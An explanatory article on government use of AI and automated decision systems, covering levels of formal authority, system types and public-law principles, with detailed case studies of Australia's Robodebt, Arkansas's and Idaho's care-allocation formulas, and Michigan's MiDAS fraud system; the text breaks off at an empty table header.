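# Giving AI systems official decision-making roles in government

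## What it means to give an AI system an official role

Governments use computer systems, some built with artificial intelligence (AI), in making official decisions, such as who receives a benefit, which firm wins a contract, or which application an inspector examines more closely. Many of these systems only answer questions or prepare papers for officials, but others issue legally binding decisions. Since 2025 a few governments have gone further, at least in name, by giving AI systems titles such as minister or board member.

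An AI system's official title is a poor guide to its power. Albania has had an AI minister, Diella, since September 2025. When opposition lawmakers challenged the appointment, the Constitutional Court treated Diella as a tool for processing data on public tenders, not as an office-holder or a ministry, so in law it decides nothing, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). In Australia, computer programs that nobody calls ministers do make official decisions. Since 2001, the head of the social security department has had the power to "arrange for use of computer programs to make decisions" on any matter that an officer could decide under social security law, according to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. Automatic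 decisions have cancelled jobseekers' income support without any consideration of their circumstances. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, reported on this practice in August 2025, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *AUSTRALIA*.

Governments hand such work to software mostly for ordinary reasons. Hoegberg, in *Automated Decision Making in Public Policy*, attributes the trend to shortages of staff and money. Australia's Attorney-General's Department, in *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), adds that a program can settle some matters almost instantly and treats identical cases the same way. Human officials struggle with this work because they must apply complicated, frequently amended statutes under time pressure and with high staff turnover. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave another reason for introducing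 Diella, to keep bribery out of public tenders. The people who write its instructions or supply its data might still take bribes, even though the software itself cannot.

Roehl (2023), in *Automated decision-making and good administration*, interviewed 43 insiders of Danish public administration and found them neither enthusiasts nor alarmists about automation. Roehl concluded that the risks tend to come with automation by default, while the benefits depend on managers working to achieve them.

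### A scale of formal authority

How much authority a system has is a question of permission. Its ability is a separate question, and the five-level scale for AI agents in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) keeps the two apart. A government can hold a very able system to answering on request, and it can give a crude one the last word. For public bodies, seven steps cover the ground:

1. Answering questions. A chatbot responds to a shop owner who wants to know which permit to apply for.
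2. Drafting. The system produces a letter, a summary or the text of a rule, and an official edits and issues it.
3. Advising. The system recommends an outcome, or supplies analysis to the people who will choose one.
4. Scoring. The system gives each case a number, such as an estimated chance of fraud, and officials use the numbers to choose which files to open.
5. Deciding unless a human objects. The outcome takes effect if nobody steps in.
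6. Deciding finally. The outcome takes effect with no human approval, although the person affected may still appeal.
7. Holding an office or a vote.

Scoring ranks above advising because a score can determine who is investigated before any official reads a file. Still, the first four steps are all decision support, meaning that the system produces a score, draft or recommendation that a human official should weigh before deciding. Steps five and six produce automated decisions, meaning official decisions with legal effect that no human makes or approves case by case. German law has a comparable category, which *Germany* (2026) translates as administrative procedures "carried out entirely by automated means". Australian usage is looser. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who commission new bills, applies "automated decision making"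 to everything from data matching upwards, so an Australian list of such systems can include some that make no decisions.

Step five keeps a human in the process, but the decision goes ahead unless that person objects, and a veto is useful only if someone has the time and information to use it. This step also seems less popular than one might expect of a compromise. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of how much AI autonomy 448 software developers would accept in their own work, 10% of responses were for this "optional veto", 16% were for full automation, and most were for less autonomy than either.

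The line between supporting a decision and making one can also blur lower down the scale. The Attorney-General's Department describes one arrangement in which a computer recommends a decision and a human signs it after little or no analysis of their own. The human has formally made the decision, and this can have large legal consequences because Australian courts generally treat only the final, operative step as a "decision", not the conclusions that lead to it. A score that settles a case in practice may therefore not count as a decision. The department accepts that some automated steps influence the outcome so heavily that they may deserve the same safeguards as a fully automated decision. This seems right, and it means that a system's legal description is not enough to place it on the scale.

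Step seven differs in kind from the others because an office is a status, and any power it carries must come from the law that establishes it. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Title | Legal power | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diella, Albania | Minister | None of its own | Processes data for public tenders |
| AI system in the cabinet, United Arab Emirates | Advisory member | Advising, without a vote | Supplies analysis to ministers |
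| AI system on a state fund's board, Kazakhstan | Board member | A vote | One vote beside those of human directors |
| AI candidates and AI-written party platforms | Candidate or party figure, in name | Answering and drafting; no state power | Supplies policy text and replies to voters |
| Language models in Washington | None | Drafting and advising; officials sign | Marks contracts for cancellation, drafts rule changes |
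| Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model | None | Scoring; officials decide | Picked out applications for closer checks in a trial |
| Medical approvals, United States | None | Advising; the payer decides | Influences which care a patient's cover pays for |
| Care hours and unemployment claims, United States | None | Deciding, in the agency's name | Cut home care; accused claimants of fraud |
| Robodebt, Australia | None | Deciding, by a method the law did not allow | Raised debts against welfare recipients |
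| Programs under laws on automated decisions | None | Deciding finally | Depends on the agency; a power on paper may lie unused |

The systems that directly touch somebody's income or care have no title at all.

### Three kinds of system

The errors an AI system makes depend a good deal on how its developers built it, but people who write about "AI in government" often treat different technologies as one. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) examined 91 widely cited papers and judged that 41% drew broader conclusions than the system under study could support. Their typology has five classes, but three are enough for most purposes: fixed rules that people write, statistical models that developers train on past cases, and large language models.

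A rule-based system follows "if this, then that" instructions. For example, if an applicant is over 18 and meets the other conditions, the program approves the payment. Most automated decision-making in Australia's federal government works this way, according to the Attorney-General's Department, though many people would not call it AI. The main advantage of these systems is that an expert can read the rules. They typically fail because someone turned the law into code incorrectly, through anything from a typo to a misreading of the statute. Rystrøm and colleagues cite the benefits platforms of Florida, Texas and California, whose failures came mostly from wrongly coded rules or from policy that was distorted when it was turned into software. Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, is another example, because it relied on averaging people's income in a way that social security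 law did not permit.

A rule can also match its specification exactly and still do harm. For example, a program that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment may shut out women who have taken maternity leave, even though the rule does not mention sex. Parliament can also change a law while the program keeps applying the old rule. The program repeats any mistake in every case it affects, which is why the Office of Parliamentary Counsel lists a large volume of wrong decisions in a short period among the main risks.

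Developers build a statistical model by giving a computer past cases with known outcomes. A training procedure then finds the combination of facts that best predicts those outcomes, so nobody writes the decision rule directly. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Pennsylvania, is a fairly transparent example. It scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect using logistic regression, a method that multiplies each fact by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. An auditor can see from the weights which facts raise a score. In more complex models, such as deep neural networks, the logic is spread over so many numbers that even experts cannot usefully read it. They have to test the model by giving it cases and checking its outputs.

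Both sorts reproduce past bias. If officials once investigated one neighbourhood more than others, the records will show more offences there, and a model trained on them will direct investigators back to it. Removing the sensitive facts does not solve this, because other facts can stand in for them. Amazon abandoned a recruitment model, trained on ten years of résumés, that marked down applications mentioning women's colleges or women's sports. Simple models also tend to fit small groups badly, because the easiest way to make them accurate overall is to fit the majority well. Even an accurate model gives only a probability, so it will flag some people who have done nothing wrong (false positives) and miss some who have (false negatives). Somebody has to choose how many errors of one kind to accept in order to avoid the other.

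Large language models are AI systems that are trained on very large amounts of text and respond to written instructions called prompts. An agency can use one without collecting data or hiring engineers, which is much of the appeal. This ease also tempts agencies to rely on the supplier's general test results instead of testing the model on their own task. New York City's MyCity chatbot, meant to help business owners with regulations, produced answers that would have led them to break the law, including one that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues attribute this more to a failure of local testing than to the technology itself. Better models will make fewer such errors, but agencies will still have to find out which ones remain.

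When asked for its reasons, a language model will produce a fluent explanation that may not match how it produced the answer. Responsibility is also harder to assign, because one company trains the model, another may host it, and the agency writes the prompt. An AI agent is a language model connected to databases and other software so that it can take a series of steps on its own. Checking an agent's individual outputs afterwards is not enough, and somebody also has to monitor the process while it runs.

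### What the law asks of an official decision

Public law had ways to hold decision-makers accountable well before computers, and most disputes about these systems depend on a few of its ideas.

The oldest element of an official role is legal authority. Officials, and machines acting in their place, may use only the powers that the law gives them. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel advises that a system making decisions under a statute needs express permission in legislation, and that the law must also name, by position, a person who bears ultimate responsibility for the result. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner counted 64 statutes with provisions of this kind. They cover 23 agencies, of which only four disclosed in the information they must publish that they used automation in making decisions. The others may have permission without using automation, but members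 of the public have little means of finding out.

Delegation is the lawful transfer of a power to decide from the body that holds it to another. Legislatures delegate constantly because they cannot run a tax office or judge the safety of a drug themselves. In the United States, Congress must give the agency that receives the power an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must speak very clearly before an agency may settle a question of major importance. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) argues that delegating to AI is comparable to delegating to agencies. Legislators and judges already oversee agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their purpose, and they manage this by granting power narrowly and insisting on procedure. Caputo accepts that the comparison has limits. An important one here is that an agency, unlike an AI system, consists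 of people whom a court can give orders to and a legislature can question.

Discretion is the freedom a law leaves an official to choose between lawful outcomes. The word "may" in a statute usually signals it, and so do standards such as "fit and proper person" or "the public interest". Legislators grant this freedom so that officials can respond to circumstances nobody foresaw. A program that applies the same criteria to everyone removes it. Lawyers call this fettering a discretion, and it can make a decision invalid even when the outcome looks sensible. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) repeats an Australian advisory council's view from 2004 that systems that make decisions, as opposed to helping someone make them, generally suit only matters without discretion. The council had rule-based software in mind. A language model can take in the particulars of a case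 in a way that such software cannot, so the objection that automation is too rigid has lost some force. Australian courts have not clearly answered whether the law allows a machine to exercise discretion, and the Ombudsman tells agencies to avoid automating it until they have independent legal advice.

Due process is a person's right to notice, reasons, a hearing and an appeal when the state decides against them. Each part depends on the one before it. People who do not know a decision is coming cannot prepare for a hearing, and people without reasons can hardly tell what to dispute. American courts expect an agency to give its true reasons, and reject justifications made up afterwards. A language model's own account of its answer is currently weak evidence of how it got there. Caputo is hopeful, and suggests that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings or monitoring its written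 reasoning could one day show more about how it decides than anyone can learn about a human official's mind.

Appeals take two main forms. In merits review, a tribunal reconsiders the case and can replace the decision. In judicial review, a court asks only whether the decision was lawful. Both begin only when somebody complains, and they mostly deal with one case at a time, while a faulty program produces bad decisions in large numbers. The Attorney-General's Department draws this lesson from Robodebt, which caused considerable harm before any review could stop it.

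## Australia's automated welfare debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Software compared the earnings people had reported to the department with those their employers had reported to the tax office, and the department demanded money where the two did not match. Catherine Holmes led a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can demand documents and testimony, into the scheme and reported in July 2023. Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in an overview that the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

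The government's case for the scheme was mainly financial. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, and some reported too little. The department had matched its records against tax data for years, but compliance officers had to review each mismatch and got through only about 20,000 files a year. For the three financial years from 2010 to 2013, the records held 866,857 possible overpayments. If the work moved online, with hardly any staff involved, the department could pursue them all. In the May 2015 budget, the government expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Ministers also presented the scheme as fair to taxpayers. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

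The Royal Commission found two faults in this reasoning. A mismatch does not necessarily mean an overpayment. The officers had also been choosing the files with the largest discrepancies, so they had probably already found most of the money.

### How the averaging worked

The scheme changed in its details over the years, but the core of it had five steps:

1. The department obtained from the tax office the total that each employer had paid a person, along with the period of employment. Employers could give this period simply as the whole financial year.
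2. Software compared the total with what the person had declared while on benefit.
3. If the figures differed, the department wrote to the person, asking them to go online and confirm or correct the tax office's figure.
4. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference, or agreed with the figure, the software divided the income evenly over the period, which for a full year meant 26 fortnights.
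5. The software recalculated each fortnight's benefit as if the average were the person's real income. The department claimed the difference as a debt, often with a 10% penalty on top.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, earning nothing and reporting this correctly. Suppose also, for illustration, that the first A$100 of income each fortnight doesn't affect the benefit (the "free area") and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents (the "taper"). The person's income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

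| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | No benefit paid | A$0 |
| Reduction after averaging | No benefit paid | 50% × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450 |

The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all, and the penalty would add A$585. The person owes nothing, but averaging has moved half of their wages into months when they had no work.

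The method gives the right answer for somebody with steady pay throughout the period. It would also have worked here if the employer had given the exact dates of the job, because the software would then have spread the A$26,000 over only the 13 fortnights worked. Many people on benefits have neither steady pay nor a full year in one job. Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme's data for the Royal Commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

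The calculations were simple enough for a clerk to do on paper and required no machine learning, but automation let the department do many more of them. From September 2016 it sent out 20,000 letters a week. Its officers had previously reviewed about that many files in a year.

### Leaving the recipient to disprove the debt

Before Robodebt, the department had to establish that somebody owed it money. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if the mismatch remained, used a legal power to get detailed pay records from the employer. Robodebt reversed the burden of proof. The department treated the tax figure as sufficient, and the person had to produce evidence against it.

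This burden was often hard to meet. The letters asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, while the department's website advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and others were unhelpful. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online, but some recipients lacked the equipment and skills to do so. Many former recipients had moved and never saw a letter.

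Only about 40% of people made contact in the department's 2015 pilots, so it had reason to expect that most people would not respond and that, under the scheme's rules, their earnings would be averaged. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaged earnings, 76% of everyone the online system had dealt with. Some people who did respond confirmed their annual total because it was correct, with no warning that the software would then spread it over fortnights in which they had earned nothing. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

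In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) gave the main reason for leaving this burden with the state. The government had far more resources and information than the people it was pursuing, many of whom were vulnerable and poorly placed to challenge a claim, so it should have made sure of its legal basis before asking for the money.

### Deanna Amato's debt

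The best-documented individual case is Deanna Amato's. Her lawyers and the government agreed the facts in the Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019). Amato worked for a café in the financial year 2011–12, began full-time study in February 2012 and received a student benefit from that April. She reported her café wages to the department. Her employer told the tax office it had paid her A$24,811 over the whole year. In 2018 the department divided this sum by the 366 days of the year and multiplied by 14, which gave A$949.05 a fortnight, and used the result in place of the wages she had declared. It decided she owed A$2,924.28, plus a penalty of A$291.10.

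Amato knew nothing about the debt. The department had been writing to an address she had left in 2014, after her benefits ended, when she had no duty to report the move. In September 2018 it took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87, and she learned of this from her accountant the following January. The department didn't use its power to get records from her employer and her bank until after she went to court in June 2019. The records showed that it had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by a total of A$486.64 in two others. It waived the A$1.48 and returned her money.

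A human official had raised this debt. By 2017 the department had changed the scheme so that compliance officers handled the cases of people who did not reply. Officers left Amato two telephone messages, and an officer applied the averaged figure less than an hour after the second message. The department told officers to treat that figure as accurate enough to establish a debt, and barred them from using the income a person had originally reported unless the person could verify it in a conversation. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun notes that Robodebt was not technically an AI system and takes the Royal Commission's basic message to be that "there should have been a human in the loop". Having a human in the loop made no difference in Amato's case because the officer was following the same faulty rule as the software.

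### Why the debts were unlawful

Averaging would have been unlawful even if its estimates had usually been close to people's actual fortnightly income. Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit depends on their actual income in each fortnight, so that people get help when they are short of money. Someone owes a debt only if they received more than this rule allowed. An annual total cannot establish that, because it does not show when the person earned the money. Australian law already allowed computer programs to make social security decisions, but this did not change the conditions for owing a debt.

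In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady earnings over the same period. In November the responsible minister announced that the department would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reports that the government then conceded Amato's case about a week before the hearing. On 27 November the court declared the debt invalid with the government's consent. Murphy later made a declaration in a class action that extended the principle to everyone in the same position. It allows averaging where there is evidence that the person probably earned at a constant rate.

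The penalty was also flawed, because officials assumed that anyone with an averaged debt had misreported their income. The department could charge the penalty only if it separately proved that the person had failed to report a change in income.

### The warnings that officials set aside

In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 therefore stated that the plan would need new legislation, and Morrison authorised officials to develop the plan and work on the legal changes. Less than two weeks later, the draft proposal for cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. Its drafters had left out any mention of averaging and had falsely written that the method of assessing income would stay the same.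 Because the number of planned reviews had not changed and the expected savings had barely changed, the Royal Commission thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved believed averaging had been dropped from the plan.

More warnings came once the scheme was running. Murphy records that by the end of May 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could reconsider benefit decisions, had rejected averaging as proof of a debt in about 29 cases. The department corrected the individual debts but did not appeal or change its method. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

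The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated in 2017. Officials at Social Services at first supplied only a new in-house legal opinion, which supported averaging "as a last resort" and cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, they produced the 2014 opinion and falsely claimed that the scheme had changed since then. The Ombudsman reported that April that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available, and ministers later cited the report as proof that Robodebt was legal. In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, sent the department a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department did not have the opinion finalised or act on it, and averaging continued for another 15 months.

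### Refunds and settlements

According to Murphy, the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the rest. Later that year it settled a class action for a further A$112 million, which Murphy approved in June 2021. Since the refunds were already under way, this sum was mostly a substitute for interest. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the action received nothing, because the department had based their debts largely on payslips and bank statements.

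Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. The judge wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission's findings about concealed legal advice weakened this view. In September 2024 the claimants' lawyers appealed against the settlement, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, and a year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The Federal Court approved this on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered to share the money, The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports, an average of A$3,800 each.

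The same article puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, compared with the A$1.7 billion that the original package was meant to save. The A$2.4 billion is close to the sum of the withdrawn debts and the two settlements with their costs, so most of it is probably money that the government had no right to claim. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) gives a loss of A$565 million, before the second settlement, which is likely a better estimate of the scheme's cost to the budget up to then.

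Money could not make up for some of the harm. When Justice Jonathan Beach approved the second settlement, he thanked Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, whose sons had taken their own lives after receiving Robodebt notices, according to the Deniliquin Pastoral Times' *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

### What happened to the officials

In a sealed chapter of its report, the Royal Commission referred Morrison and five senior public servants to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. According to SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog*, the anti-corruption body decided in June 2024 not to investigate, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. It then opened an investigation in April 2025.

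The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), published in March, found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had misled colleagues at Social Services in 2015 by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators were more cautious than Holmes about whether Withnell had meant to mislead cabinet. They did not find that he had, and they thought it possible that he had come to believe the scheme needed no legislation.

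Neither official will face prosecution on these findings. The most important evidence was each official's admissions to the investigators, which prosecutors cannot use in a criminal trial under Australian law. The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026) notes that both had retired from the public service.

The investigators cleared the other four of corruption. According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, they accepted that Morrison could rely on his department's advice and held public servants responsible for misleading cabinet. However, Morrison had signed the February 2015 briefing that said the plan would need legislation, and the proposal that reached cabinet weeks later said it would not.

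A separate disciplinary inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Kathryn Campbell, a former head of Human Services whom the anti-corruption investigators cleared, committed 12 of the breaches, including failing to ensure that anyone sought legal advice. Parliament had to amend the law in August 2024 to make clear that the Australian Public Service Commission could investigate former department heads. The people who designed and defended Robodebt were easy enough to identify, so the software had little to do with the difficulty of holding them to account.

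## Care hours, unemployment claims and medical approvals in the United States

American states have also automated benefit decisions with fairly simple software, and Arkansas is one of the best-documented cases. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgment to set how many hours of help disabled and elderly people received at home. The program, ARChoices, is part of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes that the federal government and the states fund jointly. It pays aides, who can be relatives, to help recipients eat, wash, dress and get out of bed, so that recipients can stay out of nursing homes. Home care is also cheaper. The department put the average total cost at $18,170 per recipient, against $50,100 for someone in an institution, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a 2017 briefing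 by the lawyers who challenged the algorithm.

### How the algorithm set the hours

A nurse visited each person at least once a year and asked more than 280 questions. Until 2016 the nurse then chose the number of hours, up to 56 a week for younger disabled adults and about 48 for people of 65 and over. After the change, nurses asked the same questions but had no say in the result. The algorithm, called Resource Utilization Groups or RUGs, worked in three steps:

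1. The software picked out about 60 of the answers, on matters such as diagnoses, symptoms, treatments and how much help the person needed to eat or use the toilet.
2. It followed a flowchart through those answers to put the person in one of 23 groups.
3. It gave the person the weekly hours that the department had attached to that group.

Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor, began developing this family of algorithms in the 1980s, originally for nursing homes. They estimate how much care one group needs relative to another, but not how many hours a state should pay for. Arkansas set the hours itself and, according to Legal Aid, admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind them. The top group was allotted 81 hours a week, but by September 2016 nobody had qualified for it. Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* that most people could get fewer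 than 40.

Nurses generally scored daily tasks from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). Because each group had fixed hours, a score of 3 ("limited assistance") instead of 4 ("extensive assistance") on one of a handful of items meant that some people lost dozens of hours of care a month. Nurses could not correct a result that made no sense. One assessor accurately recorded that an amputee had no foot problems.

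*Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) reports that the new system cut the care hours of Bradley Ledgerwood, a town alderman with cerebral palsy, from 56 to 32 a week, though his condition had not changed. His mother had given up her job to look after him, and the family began to consider a nursing home. Tammy Dobbs, who also has cerebral palsy, lost 24 hours a week too. The legal research service Midpage (2017) summarises evidence from other claimants, who described going without food and staying in soiled clothing.

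The department reviewed the results in May 2016 and found that it had cut the hours of 47% of recipients, or about 4,000 people. It did not publish the size of the cuts or of the increases other recipients received. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who brought the main cases, found that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026).

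### The case against nurses' discretion

Arkansas officials argued that the old system invited favouritism and arbitrary decisions, because nurses could award whatever hours they thought necessary. Two people with the same needs might get different amounts of help. The federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use "an objective tool", according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services. A federal official later wrote that CMS would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

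Consistency matters when a state rations care, but recipients pointed out that Arkansas had produced no evidence that its nurses were biased. The algorithm also left some discretion in place, because nurses still had to judge whether someone needed limited or extensive help. De Liban found people whose scores varied widely between assessments although their condition had not changed. Fries replied that studies suggest this rarely happens. When it did, a modest disagreement between two nurses could place someone in a different fixed group and greatly change the care they received.

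Arkansas could also have been objective without making such an abrupt change. Fries says he advises governments to exempt existing recipients or adjust their care gradually, and to give staff some room to change the results. He says Arkansas ignored this advice.

### The errors that came out in court

In October 2016, during a federal trial over the cuts, De Liban asked Fries to work out by hand which group one claimant, Ethel Jacobs, belonged in. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the department had been using the wrong calculation and agreed to restore her hours.

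The department's software supplier had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes. Fries later estimated that this had disadvantaged about 19% of recipients, though he called the choice between versions marginal and denied that it was an error. New York used the same version. The supplier did accept blame for incorrectly coding cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few.

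According to Legal Aid, the director of the responsible division and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of no colleague who could explain it. The department's appeals process did not expose the errors. At one point before the federal ruling, 196 people had appealed and nine had won, most of them on procedural grounds. When officials learned of the cerebral palsy error, some suggested in internal emails that people who had not appealed had given up their right to challenge the cut, although those people would have had to find a software error that the department itself had missed.

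### What the Arkansas courts held

Under *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 Supreme Court decision, a state must give people notice of its reasons and a hearing before it takes away benefits they live on. Courts also require "ascertainable standards", meaning written criteria detailed enough for someone to check whether a decision was fair.

Ledgerwood and Jacobs relied on these rights when they sued in federal court in 2016. In July the judge dismissed Ledgerwood's claim for lack of standing, meaning that he had no injury at the time that the court could act on. The judge barred the department from cutting Jacobs's hours before the final ruling but refused to stop it from using the assessment tool, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas' *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016).

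In November, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for Jacobs on notice and for the department on ascertainable standards. Brown and colleagues explain that the department had met the standards requirement by handing over the algorithm during the lawsuit. From then on, it had to explain each cut as specifically as was reasonably practicable, referring to the person's assessment, their group and the algorithm, but it did not have to explain how the algorithm worked in general. Dobbs got her hours back after the ruling, then lost them again once the department had rewritten its letters.

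In January 2017 Ledgerwood and six others sued in state court on a different ground. Arkansas law requires an agency to give the public at least 30 days' notice of a new rule and a chance to comment. The department had announced the ARChoices rules without mentioning the new way of allocating hours, and had told participants by letter that they would continue to receive "the same services". In February the court temporarily stopped the department from reassessing the seven claimants or cutting their hours.

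The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld this order in November 2017. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the court agreed that the claimants had shown irreparable harm and were likely to win, and held that they did not have to go through the department's appeals first. Because the order was temporary, the justices did not finally decide whether the rule was valid.

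In May 2018, circuit judge Wendell Griffen held that the department had not substantially complied with the notice requirement, and barred it from using the algorithm for anyone in the state until it had properly made a rule. Within days the department obtained an emergency rule, which needs no public notice, saying it had no other way to assess people. Griffen called this "a manufactured emergency" and found the department in contempt of court.

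The state Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding in April 2019 by five votes to two, because it considered the emergency rule a proper way to comply with the order, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The ruling made little practical difference by then, because the department had taken public comments, held five hearings and adopted a permanent rule, and Griffen had lifted the ban in October 2018. The interruption had left almost 2,400 applications and more than 2,800 annual assessments waiting. In January 2019 the department replaced the algorithm with another method. Legal Aid sued again over later cuts, and the department agreed to pay $460,000 and change its procedures, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

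None of these rulings barred states from allocating care by algorithm or found that the algorithm gave people too little care. Arkansas could keep the same formula and satisfy the federal court by writing better letters and the state court by consulting the public first.

### A formula too unreliable to be lawful

Idaho lost a class action over a formula it began using in 2011 to set the care budgets of people with developmental disabilities. According to Senate testimony by Eppink (2023), a lawyer who challenged the formula, it sat in the hidden cells of a spreadsheet, and staff had brainstormed the assessment questions that fed it without validating them. Larkin Seiler, one of more than 4,000 people in the class action, had a budget of $52,000 in 2007 and $28,000 by 2012. When people asked how the state had calculated their budgets, it called the formula a trade secret.

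In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, decided in 2016, a federal court found the formula so unreliable that its results were arbitrary, which violated due process. The state built the formula from only 733 of its 3,512 past records, the ones it considered complete and reliable. Assessors had to copy large amounts of data by hand, which made errors likely. The state knew the formula needed yearly updates for current costs but did not make them, and it never checked whether the budgets met people's needs. The court also ordered the state to make sure everyone had a suitable representative to help with an appeal.

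How much a state must disclose still varies from court to court. West Virginia kept secret the factors in its care-budget algorithm and their weights, and a federal court found that people could not meaningfully challenge their budgets without that information. The court later approved notices that briefly explained the calculation. The Arkansas court required notices to mention the software, but the courts in the West Virginia and Idaho cases did not. Challenges over notice are easier to win than challenges to the formula because the claimant does not need a statistician, but they leave the state more freedom to keep using the algorithm.

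### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to issue findings that people had obtained benefits by fraud. The agency needed money. According to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, it owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and auditors found that it had failed to collect fraud penalties for over three years.

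MiDAS compared claims with employers' quarterly wage reports. If an employer had not broken the wages down by week, the software spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Robodebt later did the same with annual income. In both systems, people who had worked for only part of the period appeared to have earned wages while receiving benefits.

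After a mismatch, the software sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire and gave them ten days to reply. The form included a question about whether they had intentionally provided false information. Certain answers led to a finding of fraud, as did failing to return the form, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The software could then issue the notice and start collecting the money without human involvement. But fraud requires intent, and failing to reply is poor evidence of intent, especially when the person may never have seen the question.

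Teddy Broe did not respond to notices from Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, which sent them to an online account he had stopped using when he no longer received benefits. The agency assessed more than $8,000 in penalties and interest and took his tax refunds in May 2015. It told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund while his case was still open. It later withdrew the findings against both men and returned their money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022).

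The figure most often quoted about MiDAS is an error rate of 93%. It comes from a first review of 22,427 cases, out of about 53,600, that the software had decided alone, according to the Associated Press (2017). A later review covered many more cases. Its results appear in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

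| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
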